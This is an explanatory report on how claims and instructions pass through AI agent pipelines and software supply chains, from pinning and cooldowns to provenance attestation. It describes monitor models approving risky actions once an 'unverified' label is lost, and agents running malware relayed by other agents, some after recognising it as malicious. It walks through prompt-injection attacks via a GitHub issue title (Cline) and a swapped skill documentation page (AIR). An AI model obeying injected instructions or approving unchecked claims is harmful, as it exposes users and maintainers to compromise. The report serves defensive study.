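Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how much a lost warning matters. The experiment used monitors, language models that approve or refuse an action that another agent proposes. Hu wrote 40 actions that would be acceptable with proper authorisation but risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard. The action stayed the same each time, but the note that came with it had four versions:

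- no mention of authorisation
- a claim of authorisation, labelled as a planning agent's unverified assertion
- the same claim without the label
- the same claim, labelled as verified

Hu tested nine open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and two hosted ones, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives average approval rates for the five monitors that clearly responded to the "unverified" label, and for one that didn't. For the open models, the rate is the probability the model assigned to approving.

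| Monitor | No claim | Labelled unverified | No label | Labelled verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

Removing the label raised approval by 38 to 93 percentage points for the first five monitors. An unlabelled claim was nearly as persuasive as a verified one.

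The rise in approvals comes partly from losing a warning and partly from the claim acting as an endorsement, and the balance differs between models. Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of the actions when nobody mentioned authorisation, but only 9% when the claim was labelled "unverified". About three quarters of its 89-point rise therefore comes from losing a warning that had made the monitor more cautious than usual. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, nearly two thirds of the rise is above the no-claim level, so the unlabelled claim worked mainly as an endorsement.

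Qwen2.5-3B has a different weakness. It refused nearly every action without a claim and approved nearly every action with one, even when the claim was labeled unverified in the note. Keeping the "unverified" label through every handoff would not help a monitor like this.

The label in the main test included the planning agent's name, so Hu also tried different wordings. With Qwen2.5-14B, attributing the claim to the requester left approval at 87%, while the word "unverified" lowered it to 16%. The monitor may therefore need to know that nobody has checked a claim, as well as who made it.

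Hu wrote the 40 actions, but the endorsement effect also appeared on two test sets by other researchers. Adding an unsupported claim of authorisation raised the average approval rate for harmful requests from 15.6% to 29.8% on WildGuard, and for unsafe tool use from 53.0% to 73.5% on ATBench.

### How often ordinary handoffs lose the warning

Hu then tested whether summarising and saving text would remove the warning without an attacker's help. Two language models judged 60 summaries and 250 memory notes. The summaries lost the warning entirely in 10% to 13% of cases. The memory notes lost it more often, in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model that wrote them. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, although it gave weight to the warning when used as a monitor.

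Even at the lower rate, with each summary having an independent 13% chance of losing the warning, only about half of the warnings would survive five rounds of summarising. The losses probably aren't independent, since a clearly worded warning may survive every round while a vague one may be lost in the first.

Hu also ran a complete chain, in which one model summarised the request, another compressed the summary for memory and a third decided whether to approve the action. The three monitors tested approved at most 5% of the risky actions when the warning was intact, but 57% to 81% after the chain.

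Monitors with the warning intact also refused between 47% and 100% of 16 safe requests, while after the chain they refused none of them. The warning had made the monitors more likely to refuse requests of both kinds, and they accepted most requests once it was lost. They couldn't reliably tell a risky request from a safe one in either case.

Simple fixes helped only partly. When Hu used a summarising model that kept the warning's wording 98% of the time, two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorisation first and mentioned only at the end that verification was unavailable, so it was no longer clear that the caveat applied to the authorisation. Telling monitors to accept only verified authorisation removed the effect in two Qwen models but made it larger in a third, and Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many safe requests that had verified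 authorisation. Hu proposes storing each claim's verification status in a separate data field attached to the claim, but hasn't built such a system.

Most of these monitors are small, older models, and a leading model might keep track of the warning better. But the largest change was in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest models.

### The same request from a user, a document and another agent

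Agents can pass on instructions as well as claims. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would run malware when the request reached them by one of three routes. A user made the request directly, the agent found it in text hidden in a document, or one agent read the document and passed the request to a second agent that could run commands.

At least one attempt to get the model to run malware succeeded against 17 of the 18 models when the request came directly, 15 when it was in a document, and all 18 when it came through another agent. The three models that resisted the request in a document, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, ran the malware when it came through another agent.

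The comparison is weaker than it looks because each model had up to 18 attempts per route and counted as vulnerable if one succeeded. A model that failed 10% of the time would still have about an 85% chance of failing at least once in 18. The counts therefore can't show whether a typical request was more likely to succeed through an agent. Even if the route made no difference, three models would all change in the same direction by chance about a quarter of the time.

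Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. The results fit this conclusion, but the agent that ran the malware also differed in other ways. Its only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, and it received the command without the document or the surrounding text that might have looked suspicious. Giving it the same bare command from a user would separate these explanations.

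Dividing the work may also have made both agents less likely to refuse. The agent that read the document couldn't run commands, so it only had to pass on a message, and the second agent only had to do its job. In every successful attack through a document or another agent, the user still got a correct answer to the original question and so had no reason to suspect anything.

In the direct test, five models identified the request as malicious but carried it out anyway. All 18 models date from July 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

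### Semantic laundering

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) explains in general terms how weak claims come to look strong. It defines a claim's warrant as the observations behind it and the valid inferences that lead from them to the claim. Semantic laundering happens when a claim with a weak warrant passes through a trusted interface and the system then treats the warrant as strong, although nobody has added an observation or a valid inference.

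Their example is a tool that assesses risk by asking a second language model. The model guesses that a task is high risk, and the tool returns this guess to the agent. Many agent frameworks record all tool results in the same way, so the guess gets the same standing as a figure from a database. Romanchuk and Bondar would divide tools into three classes:

- Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the state of the world.
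- Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations in a fixed way.
- Generators, such as language models, produce new claims, which a system should never record as observations.

The paper also offers a proof that circular justification is inevitable in systems that treat agents' claims and tool results as interchangeable, accept every tool result as an observation, and let models' claims influence which claims the system accepts. One model's opinion can then count as evidence for another's, and using a better model wouldn't prevent this. The conclusion follows fairly directly from the assumptions, so the proof is most useful for showing designers which assumption to drop. The paper reports no experiments.

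Hu's results supply some of the missing evidence. An unlabelled claim of authorisation received about as much approval as a verified one, although nobody had verified anything in between, as the definition describes. The results from Lupinacci and colleagues are less direct evidence because they concern commands, which can't be true or false. But the command had more influence on some models when it came from a fellow agent, even though nothing new supported it.

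The three classes don't fully settle how to treat a web page. A browsing tool reliably observes what a page contains, but not whether it is true. A system that classed the tool as an observer and trusted its results would pass on any false claim it retrieved as if it were verified. To avoid this, the system would have to record "this page claims that the makers approve" and keep "this page claims that" through every summary, which many of the models Hu tested failed to do.

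### How an issue title led to a package release

Hu and Lupinacci and colleagues ran experiments on test systems. Real attackers have also passed text through an agent into ordinary software. The clearest case is the compromise of Cline in February 2026.

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an automated job in which Anthropic's Claude read and answered each new issue on the project's GitHub page. Claude could run commands, whoever had opened the issue. Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, described how text in an issue's title could lead to the credentials for publishing Cline:

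1. The job put the title into Claude's prompt, and Claude followed an instruction in it to install a package.
2. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline's own repository, but the code came from the attacker's copy. An install script then ran code that Claude hadn't seen.
3. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that this job shared with others in the project.
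4. A nightly release job loaded the altered files. This job could use the publishing credentials, so the attacker's code could steal them.

The planted text became running code at the second step, and after that the attack worked like any other software supply chain attack. It also needed two confused deputies, programs tricked into misusing their authority. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), Claude's job could read the repository but not change it. The release job had much more authority, and it trusted a cache that Claude's job could fill.

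The prompt labeled the title as a title and named the account behind it, but Claude Opus 4.5 still ran the command in all of Khan's tests. The same model had resisted most single attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, so a model with a low average attack success rate can still be vulnerable to particular attacks that work nearly every time. npm 12 now blocks such packages by default, though an agent that can run commands might override the setting.

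Khan demonstrated only the first part of this route, on a copy of the repository. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes his later statement that he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository. He reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and sent several more messages, but nobody at Cline acted on them. When he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the vulnerable job within 30 minutes.

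By then, somebody else had already used the method. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) investigated with the help of an AI tool and recovered a deleted issue from a public archive. An unknown account had opened it on Cline's real repository on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's post. Its title copied text from Khan's test repository, which had been public. Khan found unusual failures in Cline's nightly release jobs from 31 January onwards. This evidence fits the route Khan described, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker stole the credential.

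Cline replaced its credentials after Khan's post but deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the stolen one active. Staff had checked an npm page that listed no active tokens, but the page didn't show the stolen one. On 11 February, Cline told Khan that all earlier tokens were invalid. Its staff had made much the same mistake as the summarising models, turning "this page lists no active tokens" into "no tokens are active".

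On 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change was an install script that added the agent program OpenClaw to the user's machine. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes, partly because it lacked the usual signed statement of origin. The release stayed available for about eight hours, and people and automated systems downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. The number of affected machines is uncertain, since one machine can download a package repeatedly.

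Researchers disagreed about how serious this was. Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly because it can run continuously with broad access to a machine. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low, since OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. Plate's description fits this release better, because the script only installed the program.

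The official advisory also rates the severity as low. Bargury disputes this, although he thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration. The rating is reasonable for what the release did, but whoever held the token could have published real malware to the same users, and Cline had believed for a week that the token no longer worked.

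## Content that changes after approval, and pinning as the remedy

People who installed Cline on 17 February had good reason to trust it, because every earlier version they had used was harmless. Programmers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use error when content can change after it is checked but before it is used. In the classic case, a program confirms that a user may write to a file, and the user swaps in a different file before the program opens it. That gap lasts a fraction of a second, but it lasts eight months for a skill that someone reviewed in April and an agent still uses in December.

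### AIR's fake skill

On 22 June 2026, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of the security company AIR published an experiment that exploited this longer gap. Hoppe later compared their report with the traces they had left on GitHub. Hoffman and Nevo say they prepared the attack in less than an hour. Their skill, brand-landingpage, had the agent interview users about their brand and then build a web page for them with Stitch, a Google design tool.

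The skill's files contained no harmful code. Its instructions had the agent read the documentation for Stitch's software kit, rely on that documentation because the kit was new and still changing, install the kit if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write all of this for a young product. Only the documentation's address was wrong, because it included the product's name but used a domain that belonged to AIR, not Google.

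The Hacker News describes what happened next:

1. AIR proposed the skill for a GitHub collection with 156 skills and around 36,000 stars. The collection accepted it after a few days.
2. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
3. At first, the link led to Google's genuine documentation, so anyone who followed it saw nothing wrong.
4. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that instructed agents to download and run a script.

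The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of all of them. It also says every scanner it tested passed the skill. The Hacker News and The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* both caution that the scale figures come only from AIR, which used the same report to promote its skill marketplace.

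Other records support parts of the story. Hoppe found the skill still in the collection in September, three months after AIR revealed what it was. A scan result on skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) shows that a scanner called Gen Agent Trust Hub rated the skill safe on 23 April. The scanner detected the link but described AIR's domain as the vendor's own.

The number of agents is harder to confirm. AIR counted the email addresses it received, while the marketplace skills.sh counted 27,500 installs. If skills.sh had recorded every install, about 95% of them would have needed to result in an agent running the script, which seems high for a tool people found through an advert. People can also install skills directly from GitHub, and the skills.sh count may leave out those installs, so the two figures may not measure the same group.

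Some scanners do flag skills like this one. In April, ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) rated a nearly identical skill suspicious. The copy in Implexa's *Brand Landing Page Designer* links to a different lookalike domain, and nothing shows whether AIR published it. ClawHub's scanner flagged the skill because it could install software and use a secret key, neither of which its listing declared, but didn't identify the domain as false. Snyk has a warning for outside addresses that can control an agent while it works, and skills.sh's *stitch-setup* (2026) shows that Snyk applied it to another Stitch skill in September. A scanner can give this warning without identifying a page as malicious, but the warning would also flag many legitimate skills, since about one in eight of those AIR examined rely on outside instructions that someone could change.

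### A package and a version label that changed

A skill can have the same weakness without linking to any page. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* describes the company's January demonstration, which used a skill for tidying up code. A Python script can list the packages it needs in comments at the top, and a program called uv reads the list, downloads the packages and runs the script. SafeDep's script named a package without giving a version, so uv would quietly fetch whatever its owner had published most recently. SafeDep doesn't blame uv. The standard for these lists recommends pinning versions but leaves the choice to the script's author.

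Real attackers had exploited a similar gap in March 2025, when they compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a component that lists the files a proposed change affects. Over 23,000 GitHub repositories used it in their automated builds. Most build files request a component by its tag, a label such as v39 that maintainers attach to one commit (a saved state of the code) and can move to another at any time. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066*, the attackers used a stolen credential to move tags v1 through v45.0.7 to a single harmful commit. Builds that had requested the same version for months then ran the attackers' code, which copied passwords and keys from the build machine's memory into the build's log. Anyone can read that log if the project is public.

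Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025) traces the stolen credential back through a chain of components. The project's build used a second component, which used a third, reviewdog/action-setup, whose tags the attackers had already moved. Unit 42 believes the attackers' first target was Coinbase's agentkit, a framework for building AI agents.

Each commit also has a hash, which nobody can move to different code. Projects that had named an earlier commit by its hash kept running the code they had chosen. But if the tj-actions project had pinned only the second component to a hash, that component would still have requested the third by its tag.

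| Case | What looked sound at first | What changed later | What would have kept the change out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIR | The skill's files and the linked page | The linked page | A stored copy or a hash of the page |
| SafeDep | The script and the package's current version | The package's newest version | An exact version, with its hash |
| tj-actions | The code behind a version tag | Which code the tag pointed to | The commit's hash |

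### How pinning works

Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version, written in npm's notation as a plain number such as 7.5.4. Developers who don't pin usually accept a range. For example, ^8.3.5 accepts any version from 8.3.5 up to, but not including, 9.0.0, while ~1.21.0 stops before 1.22.0. These ranges rely on a convention that the first number changes when an update may break other people's code, the second when it adds features and the third when it only fixes bugs. Attackers can ignore the convention, and a harmful release numbered as a bug fix will fall within nearly everyone's range.

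A lockfile pins the whole dependency tree, including packages not listed directly in the project. The programmer Simon Willison locked two Python packages and everything they needed, and the resulting file was 519 lines long.

Pinning a version number only works if the registry sends the same file every time, so lockfiles usually record a hash of the file as well. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so capitalizing one letter produces a very different hash. Nobody has publicly shown two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. When npm installs from a lockfile, it calculates the hash of each download and rejects any file whose hash doesn't match the recorded one.

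Web browsers can make the same check, called Subresource Integrity. If a site loads a script from another company's server, the site's author can put the script's hash beside its address. The browser downloads the script and runs it only if its hash matches. If the other company later changes the file, visitors' browsers won't run the new version. The check covers only scripts and style sheets that carry a hash, so if an approved script loads another script, the second one needs its own hash. The check also isn't practical for adverts, which change constantly.

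A hash doesn't show who wrote something. Anyone can copy a project on GitHub and add a commit to the copy, and Unit 42 found that people can then request that commit through the original project's address. An agent could therefore pin a stranger's code that appears to come from the project. Signatures are a separate remedy for that problem.

### A pin that detects nothing

Suppose that a company approves a skill like AIR's and wants to know if it ever changes. A program hashes every file in the skill's folder, lists the file names and hashes in alphabetical order, and hashes the list. The result is one hash for the whole folder, which changes if anyone edits, adds, removes or renames a file. Two months later, the owner of the linked page rewrites it. (The hashes below are invented and shortened.)

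| Item | On the day of review | After the linked page changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SKILL.md, which contains the link | 4e1a | 4e1a |
| The bundled script | 90c7 | 90c7 |
| The whole folder | b25d | b25d |
| The page behind the link | 6f38 | d91c |

The folder's hash is identical, so the program reports no change. The report is correct, because the folder contains the page's address but not its text. Even running the check every minute wouldn't detect changes to that text.

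The company could record the page's hash too. The program that fetches pages for the agent would compare hashes before passing on any text, much as a browser does with scripts. This would also catch a server that shows reviewers one page and agents another. But correcting a spelling mistake would block the page just as a malicious edit would. Pages that display the date or rotating adverts rarely produce the same hash twice, so the program would have to extract the main text and hash only that.

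### Pinning only direct dependencies

Software developers have more experience with incomplete pins. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) tested the common advice to pin direct dependencies, the packages that a project names itself. They reconstructed what 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other projects that use npm would have installed at five points over a year, then repeated this with every direct dependency pinned. They counted floating dependencies, the places in the dependency tree where a version range would let in a new release automatically.

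| Average per project | Without added pins | All direct dependencies pinned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floating dependencies | 432.35 | 427.83 |
| Packages with known security flaws | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |

Pinning removed about 1% of the places where a malicious release could enter, while the number of packages with known flaws rose by 27%. The 27% figure is at the high end because the simulated projects never updated their pins during the year. A team that reviewed and updated its pins every month would miss fewer fixes but have more work to do.

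The benefit also depended on the size of the project. In the researchers' statistical model, where F is the number of floating dependencies and n is the number of packages in the tree, pinning has this effect:

change in ln(F + 1) = −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n)

This means about 28% fewer floating dependencies for a tree of 10 packages, about 12% fewer for 100 packages, and about 6% more for 1,000 packages. The effect reverses at around 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects in the sample were at least that large.

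Pinning can backfire because npm can install several versions of the same package. Suppose a project accepts any 2.x version of a text parser, and another of its packages needs version 2.3 or later. One copy satisfies both. If the project pins version 2.1.0, npm has to install both 2.1.0 and a newer version, and each can bring its own dependencies with their own version ranges. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so He and colleagues expect pinning direct dependencies to have little benefit there, but not to backfire.

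The paper's title therefore applies to pinning direct dependencies, not to lockfiles. He and colleagues recommend that applications store a lockfile with their code, as 44% of the GitHub projects did. Their measure also counts the ways an attacker could get in, not actual attacks.

They also simulated sharing the work among package maintainers. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies and reviewed every update, the average reach of an attack on npm's most influential packages would fall by 30%. If those maintainers could pin their whole dependency trees and pass the pins on to users, it would fall by 76%. Both figures are best cases, because the simulated reviewers act immediately and never miss anything. The results suggest that an organisation with many agents would do better to have one team review a shared set of skills than to expect each employee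 to pin their own.

### Waiting before adopting a release

Many malicious releases are discovered quickly, although He and colleagues note that the whole debate assumes they go unnoticed for a long time. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that William Woodruff, who has campaigned for waiting periods, examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had an attack window of less than a week. A waiting period, or cooldown, makes a package manager ignore any version younger than a set age, so that others have time to find a problem first.

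Five JavaScript package managers added support for waiting periods between September 2025 and February 2026, with npm the last to do so. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has offered them since July 2025 and now waits three days by default. It exempts security updates from the wait, which avoids much of the problem that He and colleagues found with pinning.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers the period when projects still had to opt in to a cooldown. It found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had done so, mostly for security. Of the settings with a general delay, 64% used seven days. Warnings from automated checking tools prompted more than half of the adoptions made purely for security, and the default in one such tool, zizmor, is seven days. That default may explain the choice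 of seven days better than any calculation by the projects. The study didn't measure whether the delays stopped attacks.

A seven-day wait would have kept out the unauthorised Cline release, which was available for about eight hours, and the harmful versions of agent-framework, which were available for less than one. Even a 30-day wait would have been too short to stop event-stream or xz. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that patient attackers can outlast any wait. Sonatype sells competing protection, but the objection is correct. A wait also doesn't protect a build that requests a component by tag, as in the tj-actions attack, because the build fetches whatever the tag points to, with no update step to delay.

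In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait depend on others getting hacked first, and doubts that this could work for a whole community. If only victims discovered attacks, universal waiting would just delay the harm. But security companies also examine new releases without relying on victims, as StepSecurity did with the Cline release, and waiting gives them time to find attacks even if everyone waits.

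Linked pages have no equivalent. A registry records when each version appeared, but a web page may show no reliable date for its last change, and no security company monitors every installation guide. An organisation could hold each new version of a page for a week before its agents saw it, but probably nobody would examine the page in the meantime. AIR's skill had already been in the collection for weeks when The Hacker News reported on it, but nobody could judge the linked page by the skill's age.

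### Tying an agent's approval to exact content

Li and colleagues count the single, lasting approval of a skill among the format's structural weaknesses. An organisation can replace it with an approval that applies only to the exact content someone reviewed:

1. A reviewer reads the skill's folder, the pages it links to and the list of packages it installs. A program records a hash for each.
2. The organisation stores the approval together with those hashes.
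3. Before an agent loads the skill, the program compares the hashes again. If they match, the agent can use it.
4. If something has changed, the agent keeps using the approved copy while the reviewer looks at the differences.

A program outside the agent has to enforce this, because an agent that can approve changes might be persuaded to approve a harmful one.

Existing tools already provide parts of what pinning requires. skills.sh's *stitch-loop* (2026) shows a verdict from Socket with a 40-character hash of the version Socket examined, so a program could refuse to apply the verdict to any other version. Some authors publish skills through ordinary package managers, which already have lockfiles. Netresearch's *Security Audit Skill* (2026) is available in numbered releases through Composer, the package manager for PHP. It had only 18 installs there in late November, so few people seem to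 get it that way.

A lockfile for skills also has to cover whatever a skill installs. Some skills declare packages from several package managers. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Skills registry threat models* that a single skill can delegate to three, each with its own rules about whether installing a package runs code. Pinning the skill fixes the package names it declares, but not the files that each package manager will download. The lockfile would need an exact version and hash for every package in all three dependency trees.

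Agents can also undo pins that people have set. In *Package security problems for AI agents*, Nesbitt (2026) says agents routinely regenerate lockfiles and choose new versions without comparing them against a known good set. An agent asked to repair a failing build might delete the lockfile because this often clears the error, and the project would then accept whatever versions were newest that day. `npm ci` reduces this risk by installing only what the lockfile lists and stopping if the lockfile doesn't match `package.json`. A reviewer can also require approval for lockfile changes. A machine-wide waiting period before new versions can be installed would limit the damage, provided the agent can't turn it off. Bundler, Ruby's package manager, lets users set the wait to zero on the command line for urgent fixes, and an agent could do the same.

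Tool servers need a slightly different pin. A server sends its tool descriptions when the agent connects, and its operator can change them later. A program can hash each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, then ask for approval again if any of them change. The security company Invariant Labs built this check into its scanner mcp-scan in 2025. The check catches a server that adds instructions to a description that was already approved. It doesn't catch the operator of a remote server changing the code behind an unchanged description, and it doesn't cover the results a tool returns, which vary from call to call.

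Approving exact versions takes a lot of time when content changes often. Suppose a company uses 20 skills with five linked pages each, and each page changes once a month. At five minutes each, reviewing the 1,200 changes a year would take 100 hours. If the company instead asks individual users to approve changes in pop-ups, many will probably click "approve" without looking.

### Stored copies of linked pages

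The company can avoid most of that work by saving each linked page in the skill's folder and pointing SKILL.md to the saved copy. The folder's hash then covers the text, and edits to the original page don't reach the agent until somebody updates the copy. This would have stopped AIR's attack if the reviewer had saved the page before AIR changed it, because the copy would have contained Google's genuine instructions.

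The copy has to include everything the task depends on. If the saved guide links to a second page, the agent may still open the live version. If the guide calls for the latest version of a package, that package will have changed by next year even though the saved text hasn't. A stored guide therefore works best together with exact package versions.

How well this works depends on why the agent needs the page:

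| Content | Does a stored copy work? | What happens as the copy ages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installation guide for a fixed version | Yes | Very little, as long as the version stays the same |
| Company policy or style guide | Yes, if its owner sends out updates | The agent follows old rules |
| Reference pages for an online service | For a while | Commands stop working when the service changes |
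| Security warnings | No | The agent misses new flaws |
| News, prices, stock levels | No | The agent gives wrong answers |

A reviewer could refresh the copies of reference pages every month and read only the changed lines. The reviewer would also need to update the copies whenever the service announced a major change.

AIR's skill appeared to belong in this middle group. In its instructions, AIR justified the live link by explaining that Stitch's kit was still changing, which is a good reason not to store a copy. A reviewer would have had to decide whether fresh documentation was worth the risk, and a stored copy refreshed monthly would probably have been enough.

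No such compromise exists for an agent that compares flight prices. It needs the current version of each page, so nobody can approve the text in advance.

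## What provenance attestation proves

A program can check who published a flight-price page, even though nobody can read the page before the agent does. Software publishers make this possible with digital signatures. A publisher keeps one key secret and gives everyone a matching public key. It signs each file's hash with the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and the file unchanged. A user who trusts a publisher's key can check a release that came out a minute ago, whereas a pin covers only content that someone has already chosen. Developers are already replacing the algorithms behind most of today's signatures because future quantum computers could break them. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography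 now protecting the internet, but it did not name any algorithm.

### A genuine signature on a sabotaged product

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. In 2020, it sent customers updates that contained a back door. Attackers, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had put malware on the system that built Orion. When a build began, the malware replaced one source file with a harmful version and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the finished updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

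Customers who checked the signature correctly learned that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had altered it after it was signed. But the signature did not cover the build process that produced the update. The harmful file was in the source code only during the build, so programmers who read the stored code would have found nothing wrong.

A provenance attestation covers some of those steps. It is a signed statement of who built or published a file, from what source and by what process.

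### From source code to signed record

For a package on npm, the process usually works like this:

1. A build service, such as GitHub Actions, fetches one commit of the project's source code and follows the instructions in a workflow file.
2. It calculates the finished package's hash and writes a statement linking that hash to the repository, the commit, the workflow file and the build service. The statement uses a format from in-toto, a framework that began at New York University. Each in-toto statement has a subject (the file's name and hash) and a predicate (the claims about it).
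3. The build signs the statement through Sigstore, a free public signing service. GitHub gives the build a short-lived token that identifies it. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, for a temporary key. It also enters the signature in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
4. The registry publishes the package together with the attestation.
5. The installer checks the signature, confirms that the hash matches the file, and compares the build service and repository with the ones it expects.

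npm has automated much of this since July 2025, when GitHub (2025) made trusted publishing generally available. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish a package, and npm gives that workflow a publishing credential that expires within minutes. The attestation comes with it automatically. Until recently, each package could have only one such arrangement, so some maintainers kept a long-lived credential for test releases. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced the end of that limit in September.

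The comparison in step 5 is easy to leave out. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* warns that "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". npm has a command that checks whether attestations are genuine, but it has no record of which repository the user expects. Many packages also have no attestation. PyPI's review of 2025 reported that 17% of that year's uploads had one, so a company that required attestations would have to do without most new releases.

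### How far to believe the build service

An attestation is only as reliable as the service that produced it. SLSA (pronounced "salsa", short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades this reliability. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
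| L2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
| L3 | A service whose builds can't influence one another or reach the signing key | Most tampering during the build |

The current version, 1.2, adds a separate set of levels for source code, which cover how a change got into the repository, for example whether it went through the required review.

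SLSA lists SolarWinds among the attacks that its higher build levels would make more difficult. They would not rule out such an attack, because even L3 assumes that the build platform is sound, and the SolarWinds attackers had compromised the platform. A draft addition to SLSA would extend attestations to the system image and hardware on which a build runs, which would move the assumption down a layer.

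Rebuilding the software elsewhere is a more direct test. If a build is reproducible, two clean machines that start from the same source produce identical files, so a file swapped on one machine shows up as a difference. SolarWinds later began building its products in parallel environments and comparing the results.

### Malicious releases with valid attestations

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026), attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. They proposed a change to the project, and an automated job ran their code with the project's permissions. That code left altered files in a shared cache, much as in the Cline attack. When the release workflow loaded those files, the attackers' code took the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to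 publish the malicious versions. The attackers did not steal a stored password or change the release workflow.

The attestations on these packages listed the correct repository, workflow and branch (a separate line of work within a repository). Some reports said they met SLSA's L3. SLSA (2026) replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, which doesn't require a service to isolate builds from one another. It added that an L3 service would have blocked the cache step. The project has an interest in defending its top level, but its published requirements do include this distinction. SLSA also concedes that no rule about the attestations' contents would have helped, because the contents were accurate.

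Both workflow runs that published the malicious versions ended in failure, and a successful release doesn't normally come from a failed run. SLSA estimates that an alert for this would have caught the attack within minutes. InfoQ (2026) reported that TanStack had no such alert and learned of the compromise from outside researchers.

Three weeks later, on 1 June, an attacker used a Red Hat maintainer's account to publish more than 30 npm packages containing a worm that stole credentials. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains how these releases got valid attestations too. Red Hat required a review for every change to its main branch, but the attacker created temporary branches instead, one of which existed for about a second, and added a fake release workflow with the expected filename to each. npm checked the repository and the filename but not the branch.

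The attestation recorded the temporary branch's name in a public log, where it remains. An installer that accepted releases only from the main branch would therefore have refused the package. Red Hat could also have used an optional GitHub setting to restrict publishing to chosen branches. BoostSecurity did not see Red Hat's configuration but inferred from the attacker's success that the setting was off.

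npm's optional approval step would probably have stopped the Red Hat releases as well. Since September, maintainers can approve a waiting release only after npm has finished scanning it for malware. The step relies on a maintainer whom nobody has fooled, though. The blog Adventures in Nodeland describes a campaign against the maintainers of some of the most widely used Node.js packages, in which strangers pressed the blog's author to install supposed review software.

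In September, the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised npm package with valid provenance (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*).

### A repository name that changed hands

Researchers at Bloom Security found a different weakness, which became public in October. When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm stored the repository's name. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm ignored the number. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could create a new one under the old name and publish the package from there.

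Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that the flaw affected more than 1,500 packages with over a million combined monthly downloads. Bloom tried the attack on its own package, and the resulting release had a valid attestation for the substitute repository. That attestation would have passed an installer's check for the old repository name, but not a check for the original repository's permanent number. Nobody knows whether real attackers used the flaw.

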